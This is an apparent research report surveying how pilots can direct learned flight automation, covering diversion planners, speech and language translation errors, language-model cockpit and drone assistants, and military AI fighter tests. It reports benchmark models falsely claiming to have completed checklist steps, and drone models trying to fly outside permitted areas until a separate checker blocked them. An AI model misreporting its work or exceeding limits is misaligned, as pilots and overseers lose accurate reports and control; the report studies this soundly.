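Each pilot chose a diversion airport in three scenarios: an engine failure, a passenger's apparent heart attack and the closure of the destination, Hamburg. In the Hamburg case, the planner's top recommendation was Hanover, which looked sensible but was filling up with other flights diverted from Hamburg. The planner didn't take traffic into account, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what the table showed.

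Six of the eight pilots in the recommendation group chose Hanover without considering the traffic. Four did so with continuous support, three with the combination and one in the baseline group. Only the recommendation group differed significantly from the baseline, and the groups were too small to show how large the effect is. Still, the captain in the invented descent faces the same risk, because other aircraft bound for her closed airport may also be heading for B.

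Highlights can bias a decision too. The planner marked slightly wet runways in red, and many pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe. This may have made Hanover more attractive to pilots who saw no recommendation.

Pilots given only recommendations didn't decide faster than pilots given only continuous support. After the engine failure, all three assisted groups decided sooner than the baseline group, by about 85 seconds with recommendations, 99 with continuous support and 119 with both. In the medical emergency, the combined group was 82 seconds faster than the recommendation group, although the statistical evidence is weak. Pilots in the combined group had often picked an airport before the emergency and used the recommendation to confirm it. After Hamburg closed, when there was little time pressure, all the groups took about the same time to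 decide.

Pilots who had recommendations could also edit the criteria behind them. Some did so because they disagreed with a criterion, others because the planner hadn't recommended the airport they favoured. When relaxing a criterion brought their airport to the top, they took this as confirmation. One pilot couldn't get the planner to recommend his choice and reconsidered his decision. Editing the criteria gives pilots control, but a recommendation that matches the pilot's choice only after the pilot has changed the criteria isn't an independent second opinion. Keeping the original ranking visible beside the edited one could reduce this problem.

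Zhang's doctoral thesis reports separate experiments in which people without specialist training relied too heavily on AI recommendations, particularly when decisions were difficult and after repeated use. Common kinds of explanation didn't solve the problem. For a diversion, it therefore seems better to show the captain the relevant facts during the flight and offer a recommendation only after she has had a chance to form her own view.

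### What the assistant should return

Suppose the captain now enters airport B. Before the aircraft turns, the assistant should show how it interpreted her instruction, including the runway and any earlier directives that still apply. It should also clearly define the figures it displays. Seventeen of the 32 pilots in the A320 study wanted to know exactly what the planner took into account, such as whether the fuel remaining at an airport included the final reserve. A captain who misunderstands that figure may accept a diversion she would otherwise reject.

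The pilot also needs to see the predicted result. Shively and colleagues suggest a "scratch pad" on which a pilot can enter a possible course of action and see the estimated risk, fuel use and arrival time before committing to it. With a learned controller, the assistant could run the policy with the new directive in a fast simulation and display the resulting flight path. Errors in the simulator would make this prediction less accurate.

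The simulation could also reveal conflicts with earlier instructions. Suppose B is 15 miles beyond the ridge and 1,000 ft above sea level. If the aircraft stays at 9,000 ft until it passes the ridge, it then has to lose 8,000 ft, or about 533 ft per mile. With its engines idling it loses only about 380 ft per mile, so it needs about 21 miles. The assistant should report that keeping the minimum height adds roughly six miles to the route, and let the captain choose between the detour and C. It shouldn't drop the height limit to reach B without telling the captain.

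If no acceptable route exists, the assistant should refuse the instruction, give the reason and leave the previous instructions in force. The reason should be specific enough for the captain to check, such as "runway 200 m too short" rather than "unable". The assistant also needs to distinguish impossible instructions from those it merely rates poorly. If an instruction is safe but inconvenient, a warning is enough, because the captain may have a reason that the assistant has no data about.

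Shively and colleagues would allow an exception to the pilot's authority. If a pilot departs significantly from the flight plan without a plausible explanation, they suggest that the automation might contact air traffic control or, in extreme cases, take over. This could help if the pilot were incapacitated, but the assistant might also misread a legitimate diversion that the pilot hadn't had time to explain. It would therefore need much stronger evidence than an unexpected turn before intervening.

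*Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from the European project SafeTeam, offers designers with little experience of human factors a way to check such designs early. They break the existing job into tasks, divide those tasks between people and automation, and then look for risks in the result. The principles include observability, predictability and directability, so designers could ask whether the captain can see, anticipate and change each step in a diversion. The project team refined the method on two of its own use cases and warns that the method can't ensure safety by itself.

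### Does more direction mean more work?

More ways to direct an assistant could give the pilot more to do and more modes to confuse. There is more evidence that the added options take extra time than that they increase workload. In NASA's ground study, each flight-plan change took 37 seconds longer with the added features, long enough for an aircraft at 300 knots to travel about three nautical miles, but participants rated their workload lower. In the cockpit study, neither time nor workload changed significantly.

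These results don't show that directing an assistant takes no effort. Both studies were small, and the electronic checklist may have offset the work that the sliders added. In the cockpit study, pilots who spent more of their time on the tablet reported lower workload, but they may have used it more because they were less busy. The pilots also had little training with the tools.

The studies measured times, ratings and choices rather than mode errors, so the concern about mode confusion remains open. NASA's planner had 13 plays and six adjustable weights. If each weight had only five settings, every play would allow 15,625 combinations. Pilots have to notice when a play has changed the weights, though they don't have to memorise the combinations. They also have to notice when a working agreement shifts tasks to the automation because they seem overloaded. Shively and colleagues point out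 that an alert about the shift could distract a pilot who is already busy, and suggest letting her start the shift herself with a button, a dial or a spoken command.

Pilots also want to spend as little time as possible managing the assistant. *Resilience Through Appropriation* found through interviews that pilots wouldn't trust a diversion tool blindly, but also didn't want to stop mid-decision to work out how far to trust it. Designers can move much of that effort to quieter parts of the flight, when the captain can look over the nearby airports and set her priorities. During the descent, she should need only a few commands and a short list of the directives in force.

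## Can pilots direct an aircraft by voice and ordinary language?

Pilots can direct an aircraft by voice when the instructions are simple, such as a new heading or altitude. Software makes many more mistakes with freer speech, particularly when it has to work out what a phrase refers to or turn a complicated sentence into a formula. Pilots therefore need to check how the software has interpreted their words before the aircraft acts on them.

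### One sentence in eight steps

Suppose the weather radar shows two storm cells (the cores of thunderstorms) ahead, and the captain says, "Stay ten miles from that cell, and above nine thousand until we're past the ridge." The instruction has to pass through eight steps, and each can introduce an error.

| Step | Intended result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | the 15 words she spoke | "nine" becomes "five" |
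| Extraction of intent | two limits, one on distance and one on height | one limit disappears |
| Resolution of references | "that cell" means the northern storm | the software picks the southern one |
| Translation | a formula with both limits | "until" applies to the wrong limit |
| Feasibility check | a route that meets both limits | the check passes an impossible route |
| Readback | the assistant repeats its interpretation | it repeats her words instead |
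| Approval | she confirms the interpretation | she confirms it without listening |
| Execution | the aircraft keeps to both limits | the learned policy breaks one |

A single language model could do several of these steps at once. The same errors could still occur, but engineers would find it harder to tell which step caused them.

### Recognising the words

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. WhisperATC is a version of the speech recogniser Whisper that researchers trained further on air traffic control recordings. *ASTRA* (2026), a paper about a training simulator for controllers, gives its word error rate as 1.19% on ATCOSIM, a set of recordings from simulated control sessions. On ATCO2, which contains real radio traffic, the figure is 16.74%. (The paper prints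 16.74% for a second result as well, so one of the two may be a misprint.)

Real controllers' speech is harder to transcribe partly because they talk fast. *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025) notes that recognisers trained on ordinary speech perform poorly on speech this fast.

Small word error rates matter more in longer sentences. If each word independently had a 1.19% chance of being wrong, the software would get all 15 of the captain's words right about 84% of the time. At 16.74%, it would do so about 6% of the time. Many errors would be harmless, such as a missing "and", but "five thousand" instead of "nine thousand" would lower her limit by 4,000 ft. The word error rate counts both mistakes equally, so a better test for a flight assistant is how often it gets the whole instruction right.

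### Working out what the captain means

Some existing systems extract only the callsign, the command and the value from a controller's message. This works for "descend to nine thousand", but they have no field for a condition such as "until we're past the ridge".

Working out what a phrase refers to is harder still. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) tested the steps separately on instructions for a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a set of traffic lights. When they replaced each phrase with a placeholder, as in "prop_1 until prop_2", the best system translated every sentence in all three sets correctly. When the software also had to find the phrases and match them to real objects, the best system's accuracy fell to between 46% and 60%. In the warehouse, for example, it had to recognise that "long chair" meant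 the bench. The language models used for matching were small and are now dated, but the captain's "that cell" poses the same kind of problem.

Newer models still make many translation errors when the logic is complicated. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 897 different temporal-logic formulas at random, turned them into English, and asked five language models to recover the formulas. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded 67.7% of the time without examples and 69.0% with a few. On instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions, it succeeded 48.4% of the time.

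These figures probably understate how well the models would handle a pilot's instructions, because some of the random formulas were far more convoluted than anything a pilot would say. Some of the English paraphrases were also faulty. The researchers rewrote 29% of them after checking, which raised the average success rate by about 9 to 11 percentage points. But accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, and sentence length mattered less, so a short sentence with a nested "until" can be harder than a long list of simple limits.

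The mistakes can be hard to spot because a wrong formula may look perfectly normal. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of a translation system's formulas were grammatically correct, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that language models handled most of its test requirements well, but often reversed an "if-then" in one and left out half of another. In the descent, a reversal would turn

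G(near the ridge → h ≥ 9,000)

into

G(h ≥ 9,000 → near the ridge)

The second formula allows the aircraft to fly low near the ridge and forbids it to fly high anywhere else.

### How the errors multiply

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five steps before the readback is right 98% of the time and that errors are independent. The chance that all five are right is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90

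If each of the five steps were right 98% of the time when tested alone, about one instruction in ten would still be wrong. If translation were right only 69% of the time and the other four steps stayed at 98%, the share of correct instructions would fall to about 64%.

Real errors aren't independent. A misheard word can cause errors in every later step, or it can produce an instruction so odd that the feasibility check rejects it. The check can easily catch a misheard altitude of 90,000 ft but may accept one of 5,000 ft. Designers therefore need to test the whole chain with the kinds of instructions pilots would give.

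### Ambiguity, missing units and "disregard"

Even perfect speech recognition wouldn't settle what the captain meant. Her sentence has at least two readings, where d is the distance to the storm in nautical miles:

- G(d ≥ 10) and ((h ≥ 9,000) U past)
- (d ≥ 10 and h ≥ 9,000) U past

Under the first interpretation, the aircraft must stay away from the storm for the rest of the flight. Under the second, it may fly into the storm once it has passed the ridge. She meant the first, but that is obvious only to someone who knows why pilots avoid storms.

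Leaving out units or labels causes similar trouble. "Two five zero" could be a heading, a speed or an altitude of 25,000 ft. "Left thirty" could mean a turn of 30 degrees or a turn to a heading of 030°.

Errors also arise when programs use different units for the same value. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a mismatch in battery readings. The documentation for a drone software library gave charge as a fraction from 0 to 1, but one autopilot reported a 77% charge as 77. A low-battery warning set at 0.25 would never have gone off.

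Pilots and controllers reduce these problems with a fixed phraseology. They say "niner" so that nobody confuses nine with five, and they say "heading" before a heading. A recogniser that expects a few dozen phrases has fewer ways to go wrong, but it limits what the captain can ask for, just as the mode control panel does. She might also forget the required wording under pressure. (A tablet, which pilots have used to give tasks to uncrewed fighters, avoids speech recognition altogether.)

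The captain could speak freely, and the assistant could answer in standard phrases that include every unit and label. A fixed phrase is better for urgent instructions, such as "stop turn", because there is no time for a discussion.

Spoken corrections need particular care. On the radio, "correction" means the speaker has made a mistake and the right version follows. If the captain says "above eleven thousand, correction, nine thousand" and the software misses the word "correction", it may enforce both limits and keep the aircraft needlessly high.

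"Disregard" tells the listener to ignore a message, but it doesn't undo what the aircraft has already done. If the captain says it halfway through a turn, she might want the aircraft to return to its old heading or just stop turning. It may also be unclear whether she is cancelling her last sentence or everything since the last readback. The assistant should say what the aircraft will now do, such as "resuming heading zero niner zero, still above niner thousand", and, if there is time, wait for her to confirm.

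A language model that takes the whole conversation as input still receives cancelled instructions, so testers should check that it doesn't go back to them later. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on a pilot's radio calls from a real flight, in 36 exchanges, with each model replying as the controller. Each model was tested once with its own earlier replies in the conversation and once with the real controller's replies instead. Comparing the two runs separates mistakes on a single message from mistakes that build up. Testers could do the same with corrected and cancelled instructions.

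### What readback can and can't catch

Pilots already read controllers' instructions back aloud so that the controller can catch mistakes. An assistant can do the same for the captain, but it should build the readback from the formula it is about to use. If it only repeats her words, she will hear "that cell" and not know which storm it has chosen.

Bayat and colleagues' system turns the formula back into English using fixed grammar rules and asks the user to confirm it before building a controller. The user can also interrupt the running controller with a new instruction. The researchers demonstrated the system on a model of a two-wheeled vehicle. They left the effect of user confirmation on the results for future work, so it isn't clear how often people would notice a wrong formula.

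People miss errors in readbacks. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, point out that checking readbacks depends on attention and memory, which suffer when controllers are busy. They built a language-model monitor that compares an instruction with its readback. It classified 91% of exchanges correctly, including unfamiliar kinds, and corrected about 97% of faulty readbacks. The data were partly synthetic, so its accuracy on a real radio frequency could be lower.

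A correct readback doesn't prove understanding either. Deng and colleagues cite the 2024 runway collision at Haneda airport in Tokyo, where a crew mistook information about the departure order for permission to enter the runway. An assistant could likewise repeat "ten miles from the northern cell" but measure from the storm's centre rather than its edge.

A readback can't show whether a learned policy will comply with an instruction, and neither can a display of the accepted setting. Suppose the assistant misinterprets ten instructions in 100 and the captain catches nine of them from the readback, so one wrong instruction gets through. If the policy also fails to follow two instructions that the assistant understood correctly, the readback won't reveal either failure. She can discover such failures only by watching the flight path or a prediction of it, though a separate safety layer can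 prevent some of them.

### The Merlin Pilot flight

Merlin Labs, an American company, has flown a system called Merlin Pilot that takes spoken instructions from an air traffic controller. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a 2026 test flight in a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aircraft, from Quonset State Airport in Rhode Island. The system interpreted instructions from a mock controller and answered by radio in a computer-generated voice. When the test pilot said "Authorize", the aircraft began turning to a new course. It later landed itself in a slight crosswind.

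This is a working example of management by consent, since the aircraft waited for the pilot's approval. But the pilot said only one word, and the new course came from the mock controller, so the flight didn't test whether a pilot could describe a route in her own words, add a limit or change her mind halfway through a turn. CNN's account doesn't mention any misheard, contradictory or impossible instructions, or give error rates. A mock controller talking to one aircraft is also much easier to follow than a busy radio frequency.

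The flight is also weak evidence about whether a learned policy follows a pilot's commands. *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (Ryan, 2026) describes machine learning in the communication system, which converts spoken headings, altitudes and airspeeds into commands for a separate flight-control computer. Merlin's own slides, *Civil & Military Certification Programs* (Trank, 2024), list "autopilot gain scheduling" among the aircraft's functions. Gain scheduling is a conventional technique in which engineers vary an autopilot's constants with flight conditions. If the flight control is mostly conventional, engineers understand the step that carries out the commands better than the steps before it.

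In August 2026, New Zealand's aviation authority completed a review of how Merlin had tested the software for both components. Ryan reports that, according to Merlin, the company and the authority have also agreed on what evidence regulators will need to evaluate the language processing. Neither step is final certification, which Merlin had planned for late 2025.

### Language models as cockpit assistants

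Other researchers have tried language models as advisers. *LeRAAT* (2025) demonstrated one in a flight simulator, where it combined live flight data with aircraft manuals to give pilots recommendations. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) tested guidance that adapted to the pilot's mental state, using eight pilots in a virtual-reality cockpit. In both systems, the assistant mainly gave the pilot information, so the studies provide little evidence about how well pilots can direct automation.

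*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models in a simulated cockpit, where they read instruments and set switches but didn't steer. The 73 tasks covered emergencies on two light aircraft, such as restarting an engine or dealing with an electrical fire, and each model attempted every task three times. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 72.6% of its runs without breaking a safety rule, but succeeded all three times on only 53.4% of the tasks.

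Most failed runs were incomplete rather than dangerous. In two-thirds of them, across all the models, the model achieved the critical goals, such as getting the engine running, but left other required steps undone. The researchers also read 557 failed runs from four of the models. In just over half, the model skipped a step it had carried out in another run of the same kind of emergency, or undid a correct setting without giving a reason. Some models reported completing steps they hadn't carried out. A pilot therefore can't treat the assistant's report as evidence that a step is done, and the cockpit display should read each switch's position from the switch itself.

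The models had no access to the emergency checklists that a real crew would use, which made the test harsh. But it was also lenient, because the simulated pilot gave only one instruction, at the start, so no model had to cope with a change of plan.

### Drones that take orders from language models

Small drones offer the best evidence about actual flight, but results in 2025 were poor. In *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025), the best combination of models completed 40% of its simulated missions. The models sometimes repeated the same command or failed to recognise the target.

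Ramos Silva and Burke did much better by giving models a set of 98 ready-made functions, such as taking off or flying to a point, and leaving stabilisation to an ordinary autopilot. Most of their simulated missions were short. Of 1,037 scored trials, 123 failed (11.9%), and some failures came from the researchers' software. They also flew three real quadcopters, indoors or in a netted outdoor cage, with a safety pilot who had an override. Models from five companies flew a mission that was new to them, and all ten attempts succeeded.

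Long missions were much less reliable. When a language model supervised a survey lasting more than ten minutes, six of nine scored trials failed. The drone's software reported progress on the current leg as if it were progress on the whole mission. The full plan existed only in the model's conversation, and models tended to accept the software's reports as correct. For a descent with several directives in force, the system should keep the list of directives outside the language model and check progress against it.

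The researchers treated the language model's commands as untrusted, so a separate program checked each one before it reached the drone. In 110 simulated trials, they told a model to fly a drone far outside the permitted area. Sometimes the model refused, and sometimes it tried to comply and the program blocked its commands, so no drone left the area.

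## What have flights of AI-controlled combat aircraft shown about human direction?

Learned agents have controlled full-size fighter jets in flight since December 2022, with pilots aboard who could switch them off. In separate tests, fighter pilots have given tasks to uncrewed aircraft. But the public accounts of these flights don't show a learned policy following a pilot's change of goal in the middle of a task.

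The flights are important evidence because most research on directing learned controllers has used simulators or small drones. But accounts of them come mainly from the military, its contractors and the aviation press, and rarely include failures or error rates.

### From simulated dogfights to a real jet

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, started its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019. It chose dogfighting, or close-range air combat, to test how well people and AI could work together. In the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, AI programs from eight teams fought in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced human pilot. Nextgov's *Critical Update* (2021) gives the score as 5–0 and describes the programme's real goal as teaming people with machines.

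*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent that came second. It had three low-level policies, each trained with a different reward to do well in particular situations, and a higher-level policy that chose which one flew the aircraft. Fifty times per simulated second, the active policy received data on both aircraft, including their position, speed and attitude, and set the flight-control and throttle inputs. This agent also won 5–0 against a human pilot who had graduated from the Air Force's F-16 weapons course.

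None of the inputs that Pope and colleagues describe is an instruction from a person. In the simulator, any aircraft that went below 1,000 ft lost the fight, so training gave the agent a reason to stay above that height. But a pilot who wanted a minimum of 2,000 ft could not have asked for it. The higher-level policy chose which low-level policy should fly. A person could have directed the agent by making that choice instead.

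DARPA then skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft and went straight to the X-62A. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reports that AI agents flew the jet in 12 tests between 1 and 16 December 2022. ACE's agents dogfought against computer-generated opponents. Agents from the laboratory's own programme, Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO), fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range. Both sets of agents kept the aircraft within real airspace boundaries.

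Four organisations supplied agents for ACE, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The programme manager reported no major issues, but said the flights differed in some ways from the simulations.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the aircraft progressed gradually from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones, and then to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 ft of each other. The Air Force has not disclosed who won.

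### Between the agent and the control surfaces

An agent's command passed through several stages before it moved the X-62A:

1. The agent received data about its own aircraft and its opponent.
2. It chose stick, rudder and throttle commands, the same controls that a human pilot uses.
3. The commands entered a separate part of the flight-control software, as if they were going to a simulated model of the aircraft. A Lockheed Martin engineer called this a "sandbox for autonomy".
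4. The flight-control system turned them into movements of the control surfaces.

*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that even a human pilot only sends requests to an F-16's flight-control system, because the airframe is unstable without it. The agents therefore relied on conventional software to stabilise the aircraft. This fits the simulator results in which a network did much better when a conventional control law moved the control surfaces.

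This arrangement made new agents easy to install but hard to redirect, because a stick command has no target heading or altitude for a pilot to change. Search, a test pilot, writes that the programme gave its teams a fixed set of observations, actions and tasks.

Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily between flights, changing more than 100,000 lines of code over 21 flights. They could also replace one agent with another in minutes. Both abilities were very useful for research, but the captain in the invented descent can't wait for an engineer to reprogram her assistant when a controller reports traffic on the left.

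### Limits on the agents

The X-62A had what its operators call safety trips. The War Zone describes these as code to keep the aircraft within an allowable flight envelope, help it avoid collisions and restrict the use of weapons. A speaker in DARPA's video about the flights said there were no violations of the training rules, which set safety and ethical norms for air combat practice.

It is harder to tell how much of this good behaviour came from the agents and how much from the safety trips. An agent that has learned to turn away from an airspace boundary shows that its training worked in that situation, but one that a safety trip stops at the boundary might otherwise have crossed it. The flight has no violations in either case, so a fair test of the agent would also need a count of how often the trips acted.

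According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and the programme added one before live flights. It is also unclear whether engineers put this rule in the agent's reward or in a separate limiter. Only a limiter would protect the airframe from a command that the agent had not learned to avoid.

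In either case, the engineers chose these limits. The accounts of the 2022 and 2023 flights don't describe a pilot entering a new floor or boundary during a dogfight. In the 2024 Guardrails flights on the same aircraft, a safety layer enforced several limits at once, but a human pilot supplied the commands.

### What the safety pilots could do

Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports the same for the earlier flights, in which two pilots aboard also switched between agents to compare them.

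Being able to switch between agents gave the crew slightly more control than an off switch would have. If one agent flew badly, they could choose another instead of flying the aircraft by hand. But switching lets a crew direct the aircraft only if someone has already trained an agent that does what they want.

No one had to take over, which is encouraging, but we can learn little from 21 flights about how rare failures are. Even if a crew had a 13% chance of needing to take over on each flight, there would be about a one in 20 chance of 21 flights in a row without a takeover. (Kohler reports 21 flights in total, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 before the dogfights began.) The engineers also kept changing the software, so the flights weren't repeated trials of one agent.

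A campaign without takeovers also provides little evidence about how well an emergency takeover would work. Kohler gives a speed of 1,200 miles per hour for the closest passes. If the two aircraft approached each other at that speed, they would have covered 2,000 ft in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot would hardly have had time to notice and correct a wrong turn, so automatic protection was essential.

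### How ACE measured trust

DARPA wanted ACE to measure and predict pilots' trust in combat automation, and to adjust that trust to match how well the automation performed. It hoped that a pilot would eventually act as a mission commander, managing several uncrewed aircraft while the automation did the flying, which meant the pilot had to feel able to look away from the flying.

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) studied nine pilots in nine short live-flight scenarios. Each pilot did a mission-management task while monitoring an autonomous agent in a dogfight. The researchers identified three possible signs of trust measurable in flight: whether the pilot disengaged the agent, how the pilot divided attention between checking the agent and other work, and the pilot's mental workload. They compared these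 with conventional trust ratings.

These measurements can show that a pilot trusts the agent, but not whether the pilot is right to. Highland and colleagues left that for later work. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, presents a way to define the difference using three probabilities:

- P_auto is the chance that the agent will succeed at a task.
- P_trust is the pilot's estimate of that chance.
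- P_man is the chance that the pilot would succeed by hand.

The pilot trusts the agent too much if P_trust > P_man > P_auto, and too little if P_trust < P_man < P_auto. Suppose the pilot would succeed 80% of the time (P_man) and the agent 70% (P_auto), but the pilot believes the agent would succeed 90% of the time (P_trust). The pilot will leave the agent in control when taking over would be better. A researcher who counted only disengagements could not distinguish this pilot from one who rightly trusted an excellent agent.

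Taylor, of the company SoarTech, also tried display cues that could help pilots judge the agent during a simulated dogfight in virtual reality. One showed whether the agent classified its position as offensive, neutral or defensive. Pilots found this useful, although some wanted to see it only when the agent was on the defensive. Another estimated the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, but this was difficult to compute reliably.

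The cue most relevant to directing the automation was a warning, some seconds in advance, of the direction and strength of the next hard manoeuvre. A pilot needs such a warning to veto a turn before it begins. The cue wasn't fully working when the pilots evaluated the display. Taylor also found that the automation could reassess the situation several times a second, so designers had to slow the display to a speed people could read. Slowing the display may not be enough to make a veto work, because the automation might have changed its plan by the time the pilot rejected it.

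Some trust experiments also used less automation than the word "autonomous" suggests. DARPA reported that Air Force test pilots had made many flights in L-29 jet trainers with sensors that recorded their physical responses. According to *Automating Flight Control*, an article about the programme, a safety pilot on those flights carried out the control inputs that the AI generated.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) similarly describes its agents as "simulated to be in control" during live combat manoeuvres. It found that a system for guiding pilots' attention raised trust and task performance and reduced workload. This is useful evidence about how pilots monitor automation, but weaker evidence about how far they would trust an agent that really had the controls. None of these experiments measured whether an agent obeyed a new instruction.

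### The X-62A in 2026

In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that its own AI agent had flown the X-62A in a project called Have Remy, in which the agent's task was to evade a missile. The Aviationist reports that the project included more than 100 test points and that test pilots aboard could disengage the agent.

Students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School defined the missile scenario and influenced the agent's training, which used billions of simulated missions. They then flew with the agent and gave feedback, and engineers updated it within hours. This gave the students a lot of influence over what the agent learned, but they used it before and after flights. Lockheed Martin said the project proved agents could be "safely monitored, understood, and controlled in real time". The company's published account supports the claim about monitoring better than the one about control, because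 the only control it describes during flight is disengagement.

In the next tests, HAVE HEAT in April 2026, an AI agent used real data from an infrared sensor to find and intercept a T-38, a crewed training jet. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. That is a substantial number for a live test, but the article doesn't give the number of attempts, so we can't calculate a success rate. It also doesn't describe anyone calling off an intercept or switching the agent to another target.

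HAVE HOLIDAYS, which ran at the same time, tested limits more like the captain's 9,000 ft minimum. The U.S. Air Force's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes the project's tests of safety rules meant to stop autonomous aircraft from violating "user-established operational limits". The project also installed an agent from an outside supplier, and a crew completed a test mission on 29 April.

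A user who can set the limits has more control than one who can only switch the agent off. But the Air Force hasn't published which limits it tested, how often the agent reached them, or whether the rules worked. It also hasn't said whether users could change a limit in flight or only beforehand. This matters most to the captain, because she doesn't learn which limit she needs until the descent.

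### A switch in an ordinary F-16

The X-62A is one of a kind, but for the next stage DARPA and the Air Force modified several standard F-16s under the VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model) programme. The added equipment lets an agent use the flight controls and sensors without changes to the jet's core software. The U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* reports that the aircraft began flying in June 2026 and that an agent first controlled one in July.

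DARPA (2026) says that the pilot can change between human and AI control "with the flip of a switch". According to Aerospace America, the pilot on the first flight with an agent in control took off, handed control to the agent, and later took it back to land.

This clearly demonstrates immediate release, one of the six properties of a dependable command. The pilot also chose when the agent should start. But the switch has only two positions, an arrangement that Woods and Sarter criticised in conventional automation. The handovers in July were also planned, so they don't show how well a pilot would cope after suddenly taking control during a violent manoeuvre.

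VENOM may give pilots more reason to direct an agent. James Valpiani, who managed the DARPA programme behind the earlier X-62A flights, told Aerospace America that the agents in those flights had "perfect" information. An agent with exact data about its opponent has less need for a pilot's knowledge. The VENOM agents will have to use the jet's ordinary sensors, which can miss things that the pilot might know about from a radio warning.

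Valpiani's plan starts with dogfights and progresses to combat beyond visual range, then to two aircraft against two and four against four, with harder opponents along the way. DARPA hopes this will lead to pilots commanding teams of uncrewed aircraft. The published plan doesn't include tests in which a pilot changes an agent's instructions halfway through.

### Giving tasks from another cockpit

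Pilots have already given tasks to uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit of another plane. Lockheed Martin (2025) announced in November that an F-22 pilot had used a cockpit interface to command a drone to fly a specific mission profile, but didn't name the drone. AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026) describes what appears to be the same demonstration, in which the pilot used a tablet to control an MQ-20, a jet-powered drone made by General Atomics.

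In February 2026 another F-22 pilot gave an MQ-20 a wider range of orders. According to General Atomics, the pilot told it to perform tactical manoeuvres, move waypoints, fly combat patrols and engage simulated threats. The company said that the drone's software used onboard sensors to make its own decisions while carrying out the pilot's commands.

Moving a waypoint is the closest of these orders to the captain's change of destination. If the drone was already flying towards the waypoint, the pilot changed its goal mid-task, but General Atomics doesn't say whether this happened. It also doesn't say that a learned policy carried out the order, and conventional navigation software can fly to a moved waypoint.

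In October 2026 the Air Force announced a similar test with a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed fighter made by Anduril. Stassis reports in Military Times that the F-22 pilot gave high-level directives, which the YFQ-44A's software interpreted and carried out in real time. The pilot acted as a "quarterback", telling the YFQ-44A what to do without steering it.

The test doesn't show that a learned policy followed the directives, even though it sounds very much like directability. Airforce Technology notes that the Air Force didn't disclose the manoeuvres, the simulated combat tasks or the details of the software, so a program with written rules might have translated each order into a route for a conventional autopilot to fly.

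The aircraft type doesn't settle the question either. AviationPros reported in February that the Air Force had integrated software from Shield AI, one of the companies whose agents flew the X-62A, on the YFQ-44A. The October test may not have used that software, and even if it did, a learned policy might have handled only part of the work.

AI agents have flown uncrewed jets in other tests. Defense Daily's *AFRL Uses Artificial Intelligence in Three Hour Sortie of XQ-58A* reports a three-hour flight by agents from AACO, the laboratory's programme that also took part in the 2022 X-62A tests. A pilot could therefore plausibly give tasks to a learned agent in another aircraft. A convincing demonstration would have to identify which part of the software was learned and show that this part behaved differently when the pilot's order changed.

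### What people could do in each test

The table shows what a person could do during each flight, according to the public accounts. A dash means that they don't describe it.

| Test | Learned controller? | Disengage | Set limits | Assign tasks | Change the goal in mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-placed AlphaDogfight agent, 2020 (simulated) | yes | — | no | no | no |
| X-62A, 2022 and 2023 | yes | yes | — | only by choosing another agent | — |
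| Pilot-trust flights | unclear | yes | — | — | — |
| Have Remy, announced 2026 | yes | yes | — | — | — |
| HAVE HEAT, 2026 | AI agent, method not stated | yes | — | — | — |
| HAVE HOLIDAYS, 2026 | not stated | yes | yes, but perhaps only before flight | — | — |
| VENOM, 2026 | yes | yes | — | — | — |
| F-22 and MQ-20, November 2025 | not stated | — | — | yes | — |
| F-22 and MQ-20, February 2026 | not stated | — | — | yes | possibly, by moving waypoints |
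| F-22 and YFQ-44A, October 2026 | not disclosed | — | — | yes | — |

No public flight test has been confirmed to show a pilot changing the goal of a controller known to be learned. In the flights where pilots assigned tasks, public accounts don't identify the controller as a learned one.

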